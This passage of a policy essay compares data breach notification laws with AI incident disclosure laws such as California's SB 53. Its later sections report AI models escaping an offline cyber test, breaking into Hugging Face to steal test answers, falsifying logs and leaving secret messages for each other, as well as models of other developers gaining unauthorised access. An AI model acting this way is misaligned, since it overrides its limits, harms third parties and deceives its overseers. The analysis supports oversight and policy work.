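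A proper test of notice fatigue would follow the same people through several notices and account for the protection they already had. The RAND survey found that 51% of people notified in the previous year had received at least two notices, but it does not report whether they responded less. There is slightly more evidence about investors. Acquisti and colleagues found no weakening of share price reactions as breaches became common in 2005, and Celeny and colleagues found no trend between 2012 and 2022. But investors' reactions are weak evidence of how notified people respond. Legislators who adopt a risk-of-harm threshold to prevent fatigue are therefore relying on a plausible guess.

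### Firms

Firms may have reason to invest in security even if investors and customers hardly react, because a breach has direct costs. ChoicePoint paid $15 million in penalties, and the retailer BJ's faced $13 million in claims from banks after a breach in 2003. When Home Depot warned investors about the cost of its breach, it mentioned liabilities, litigation and repairs, but didn't mention losing customers.

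*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) directly measured how promptly firms updated their web server software, the program that delivers a website's pages. Old versions often have known security holes. The data cover 213,810 American companies from 2000 to 2018 and come from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of websites and records which server software they use.

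The estimate for California's 2002 law uses a much smaller group, about 14,000 to 15,000 websites. They belonged to businesses with mainly local customers, such as restaurants, shops and nursing homes, so those outside California had little reason to comply with its law. All of them ran Apache, free server software that users had to update themselves. After the law, Californian firms' software was 0.33 months (about ten days) newer than it would otherwise have been, against an average age of 19 months. The improvement was between 1.7% and 2.7%, depending on how Murciano-Goroff treated firms that hid their version number, and between 6.6% and 7.9% for firms with more than 250 employees. Users of Microsoft's server software showed no significant change, but the data did not record its smaller security updates.

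Ten days makes little difference to the risk of a hack. Murciano-Goroff found that firms with older software were more likely to suffer one, and states that each extra month raised the odds by 18.5%. But the coefficient, 0.17, applies to the logarithm of the software's age, so the 18.5% is the increase for software that is 2.7 times as old. For software that is 1.7% newer, the change in the odds is:

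0.983^0.17 = 0.997, or a fall of 0.3%

Even for the larger firms, the fall would be only about 1.4%. The updates matter more as a sign that managers were paying attention, since attentive managers may also have improved security in ways the data do not capture. However, California was the only state with a law for most of this period, so some other change specific to Californian firms could also explain the ten-day difference.

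Kim and colleagues, whose firm-level data showed fewer breaches after the laws took effect, found larger changes in management. Firms subject to the laws were more likely than other firms to appoint executives who specialised in IT and to repair weaknesses in their IT-related internal controls, the procedures meant to keep a company's systems and records reliable. The repairs are better evidence than the appointments, since a firm can appoint an executive largely for show.

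Spending more on security does not always reduce breaches. Li and colleagues (2021), whom Hydari and colleagues cite, found that investment in IT security reduced breaches at less digitalised organisations but increased them at highly digitalised ones. They attribute the increase to sophisticated hackers, who take such investment as a sign that a target is worth attacking. Kim and colleagues found the opposite pattern for notification laws, which reduced breaches most at firms with more digital and intangible assets.

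The clearest sign that firms respond to the details of a law comes from encryption. Murciano-Goroff reports that Miller and Tucker (2011) found hospitals encrypted more of their data in states whose notification laws exempted encrypted data. Encryption protects patients as well as sparing the hospital a notice, but it limits the damage from a breach rather than preventing one. It may not help at all against an intruder who logs in with an employee's password, as the hacker did in South Carolina.

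## What do these findings imply for laws that make AI developers disclose?

Hospitals encrypted more data where encryption exempted them from breach notification, which suggests that organisations pay attention to what triggers a duty to disclose. AI disclosure laws set a much higher threshold for disclosure than breach notification laws do. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers, and the Californian agency that receives incident reports said OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.

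### What the laws require

AI disclosure laws contain two separate duties. Developers must report serious incidents to a government agency, mostly in confidence, and they must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. The first American law of this kind, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies to "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow it closely. The rules for incident reports are:

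| Law | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly anonymised summary | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by the office | $1 million, then $3 million |
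| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Yearly anonymised summary, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" | European AI Office | No duty to publish | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports the New York penalties, and Hoodline (2026) gives the same amounts for Illinois. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that in all three states only the attorney general can enforce the law, and private parties cannot sue under it.

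The three states define a reportable incident identically. It must be one of the following:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
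- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The EU duty applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Its definition of a serious incident includes a single death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so it covers much smaller incidents than the American laws do.

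SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, secure model weights and respond to incidents. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. The law sets no particular standard for any of this, as a California State Assembly analysis points out, but a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

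### Whether an incident can be recognised

MS Law Group, a law firm, compares the Illinois reporting rules to breach notification laws because both set short deadlines and prescribe what a report contains. It adds that in Illinois a model's behaviour, rather than compromised personal data, triggers a report. Many breach laws require notice whether or not anyone has been harmed, but three of the four AI triggers apply only after harm has occurred. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone, the first trigger would not apply. Even a breach law with a risk-of-harm threshold is stricter, since it requires notice when harm is likely.

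The first serious test came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test. About 700 AI agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

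Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that the state laws arguably did not cover the attack. Nobody was injured, so only the deception trigger could apply. The models might have deceived OpenAI, or they might just have used every available means to solve the task. The test was designed to provoke hacking, but not an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests probably did not apply. Because the damage was limited, a material increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest element to establish. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those incidents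 either.

Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot tell whether a model deceived it, or whether risk has risen, until someone investigates. A report is supposed to start that investigation. They would require reports of unexpected events, dangerous capabilities and security failures even when no harm followed.

Developers also have to notice an incident before they can report it. SB 53's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly has less to report. KQED reports that Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. The models had also faked parts of their activity logs. Judging from breach laws, underreporting is likely to be at least as serious a problem for AI. Some listed companies withheld news of cyberattacks until outsiders exposed them, and an AI incident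 inside a laboratory may leave no outside victim to expose it.

Even with complete reports, researchers would struggle to measure whether AI disclosure laws succeed. They could compare states with and without breach notification laws, but frontier developers offer the same models nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, which leaves no unaffected group of American developers for a difference-in-differences study. There are also too few frontier developers to calculate a reliable average.

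### Whether anyone can act on a report

Someone who learns that a thief has their Social Security number can freeze their credit file. Victims of most AI incidents have no equivalent step to take, and SB 53 does not require the developer to tell the people or companies its model has harmed, though a company that loses personal data in an AI incident may still have to notify people under a breach notification law. Arnold and Llerena suggest that governments should warn other companies when an incident reveals a software flaw that affects them, which would give at least some recipients a way to act. Under the current laws, experience with breach notices suggests that victims will gain very little protection by acting on what they learn.

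Incident reports are also unlikely to create pressure from investors and customers, because the reports are confidential. Published frameworks and voluntary announcements could still prompt a reaction, but investors and customers reacted only weakly to data breaches and will probably not react much more strongly to AI incidents. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta earn most of their revenue from advertising, so only a very serious AI incident would move their share prices much. Developers that are not publicly traded have no daily share price that could fall. A customer who left OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack might choose Anthropic or Meta, whose models had also gained unauthorised access to other companies' systems.

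The penalties give developers little reason to fear the state laws. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's sales. For an invented developer with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fines for a single violation would be:

California: $1 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.005% of revenue

EU: 3% × $20 billion = $600 million

Late in the passage of SB 53, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a legislative analysis. Even $10 million would have been small for a company of that size.

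The best reason for optimism about AI disclosure laws is that developers report directly to a government agency. Kesari found larger falls in identity theft where firms also had to notify a state regulator, although that result depended heavily on a few states. Identity theft and AI harms are very different, but if the finding holds for AI, these laws start with an advantage that many early breach laws lacked. They also cover so few companies that an official can get to know each frontier developer, which no state could do for every shop, school and hospital that holds personal data.

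The agency still needs information and the power to use it. A report in California only has to include the date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It could leave out how the developer detected the incident and how long this took, two of the things Arnold and Llerena wanted OpenAI to explain. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review each report and lets it pass reports to other parts of government, but gives it no power to demand more detail. New York's law looks stronger. Its new office can issue regulations and charge developers fees to fund oversight, according to Fisher Phillips, a law firm. It is unclear whether the office will hire people who understand frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state commissioned before SB 53, warned that governments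 might lack the resources to monitor reports and that "adverse events" would be hard to define, according to Inside Global Tech (2025).

### The first year under SB 53

There is little direct evidence yet that SB 53 has changed what developers do. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until 1 January 2027. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

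The published frameworks have at least given outsiders something to check. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan 2026, in Fortune). OpenAI disputed this and said its safety report had only clarified ambiguous language in its framework. Outsiders could not have made such an accusation about a confidential incident report. But the dispute also shows a weakness, because a developer writes the framework it will be held to and is therefore safer making vague promises.

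Later that summer, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold for cyberattacks, and that the company had paused some internal work on it until security was stronger. This is how a framework is supposed to work, with a threshold set in advance and a response when a model reaches it. But the pause is weak evidence for the law, because it came less than a month after OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack in detail at a security conference, and because major developers published frameworks voluntarily before SB 53 required them.

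The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which university researchers score developers' disclosures out of 100, provides a rough baseline. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, just before SB 53 took effect. The researchers changed some of the companies they scored and some of the criteria between the two editions, so the fall does not mean that each developer disclosed that much less. The index also covers many subjects that SB 53 does not, such as training data.

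State enforcement has followed public disclosure. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The lawsuit is a much greater threat to a developer than a $1 million fine. Because OpenAI had announced its role itself, the lawsuit also gives other developers a reason to keep quiet about incidents that no law requires them to report.

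People who study these laws disagree about how much to expect from them. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) dismisses SB 53 as "disclosure of intentions", with no requirement that developers demonstrate safety or that anyone verify their compliance. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, are more hopeful. They argue that SB 53 produces evidence that policymakers need before they can write better rules, and that disclosure should lead to verification by government. (Contributors to their report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.)

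Events since July support part of the hopeful case. After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November the state proposed wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Disclosure therefore seems able to change policy even when customers and investors do nothing. But these disclosures were voluntary, so SB 53 deserves little of the credit.

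### Audits and evaluators inside laboratories

One obvious way to address underreporting is to have someone other than the developer check. From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent third party audit them every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explain each deviation, and the developer must then publish a redacted copy of the report with a summary. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* mentions only a "high-level summary", which would let the public check far less.

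An earlier version of California's SB 53 also required audits, starting in 2030, but the final law does not. In September 2026 the state enacted two laws on AI auditing, one of which creates a register of auditors by January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Neither the register nor a yearly audit would necessarily reveal an incident soon after it happened. An auditor who relies on the developer's records could also miss incidents that the developer never detected.

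Evaluators who work inside a laboratory can see more. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave access to researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks. They found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and falsified logs, details that a Californian incident report need not contain. But OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem, both of which a regulator would want to know. Access does not make evaluators independent if the developer chooses their questions.

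Employees are another check, since they may know about incidents that auditors and evaluators miss. SB 53 forbids retaliation against those who report serious dangers or violations, but its specific protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, and Winshell (2025) argues in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments weakened the safeguards.

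The GDPR requires organizations to keep an internal record of every breach, whether or not they report it. AI disclosure laws could require a similar log of incidents with little extra burden, and auditors could then see which incidents a developer had decided not to report. It is an inference that this would work as well for AI, and a log would not help with incidents that nobody noticed. Such a requirement would have made OpenAI keep a record of the Hugging Face attack for inspection, even though the state did not consider the attack reportable.
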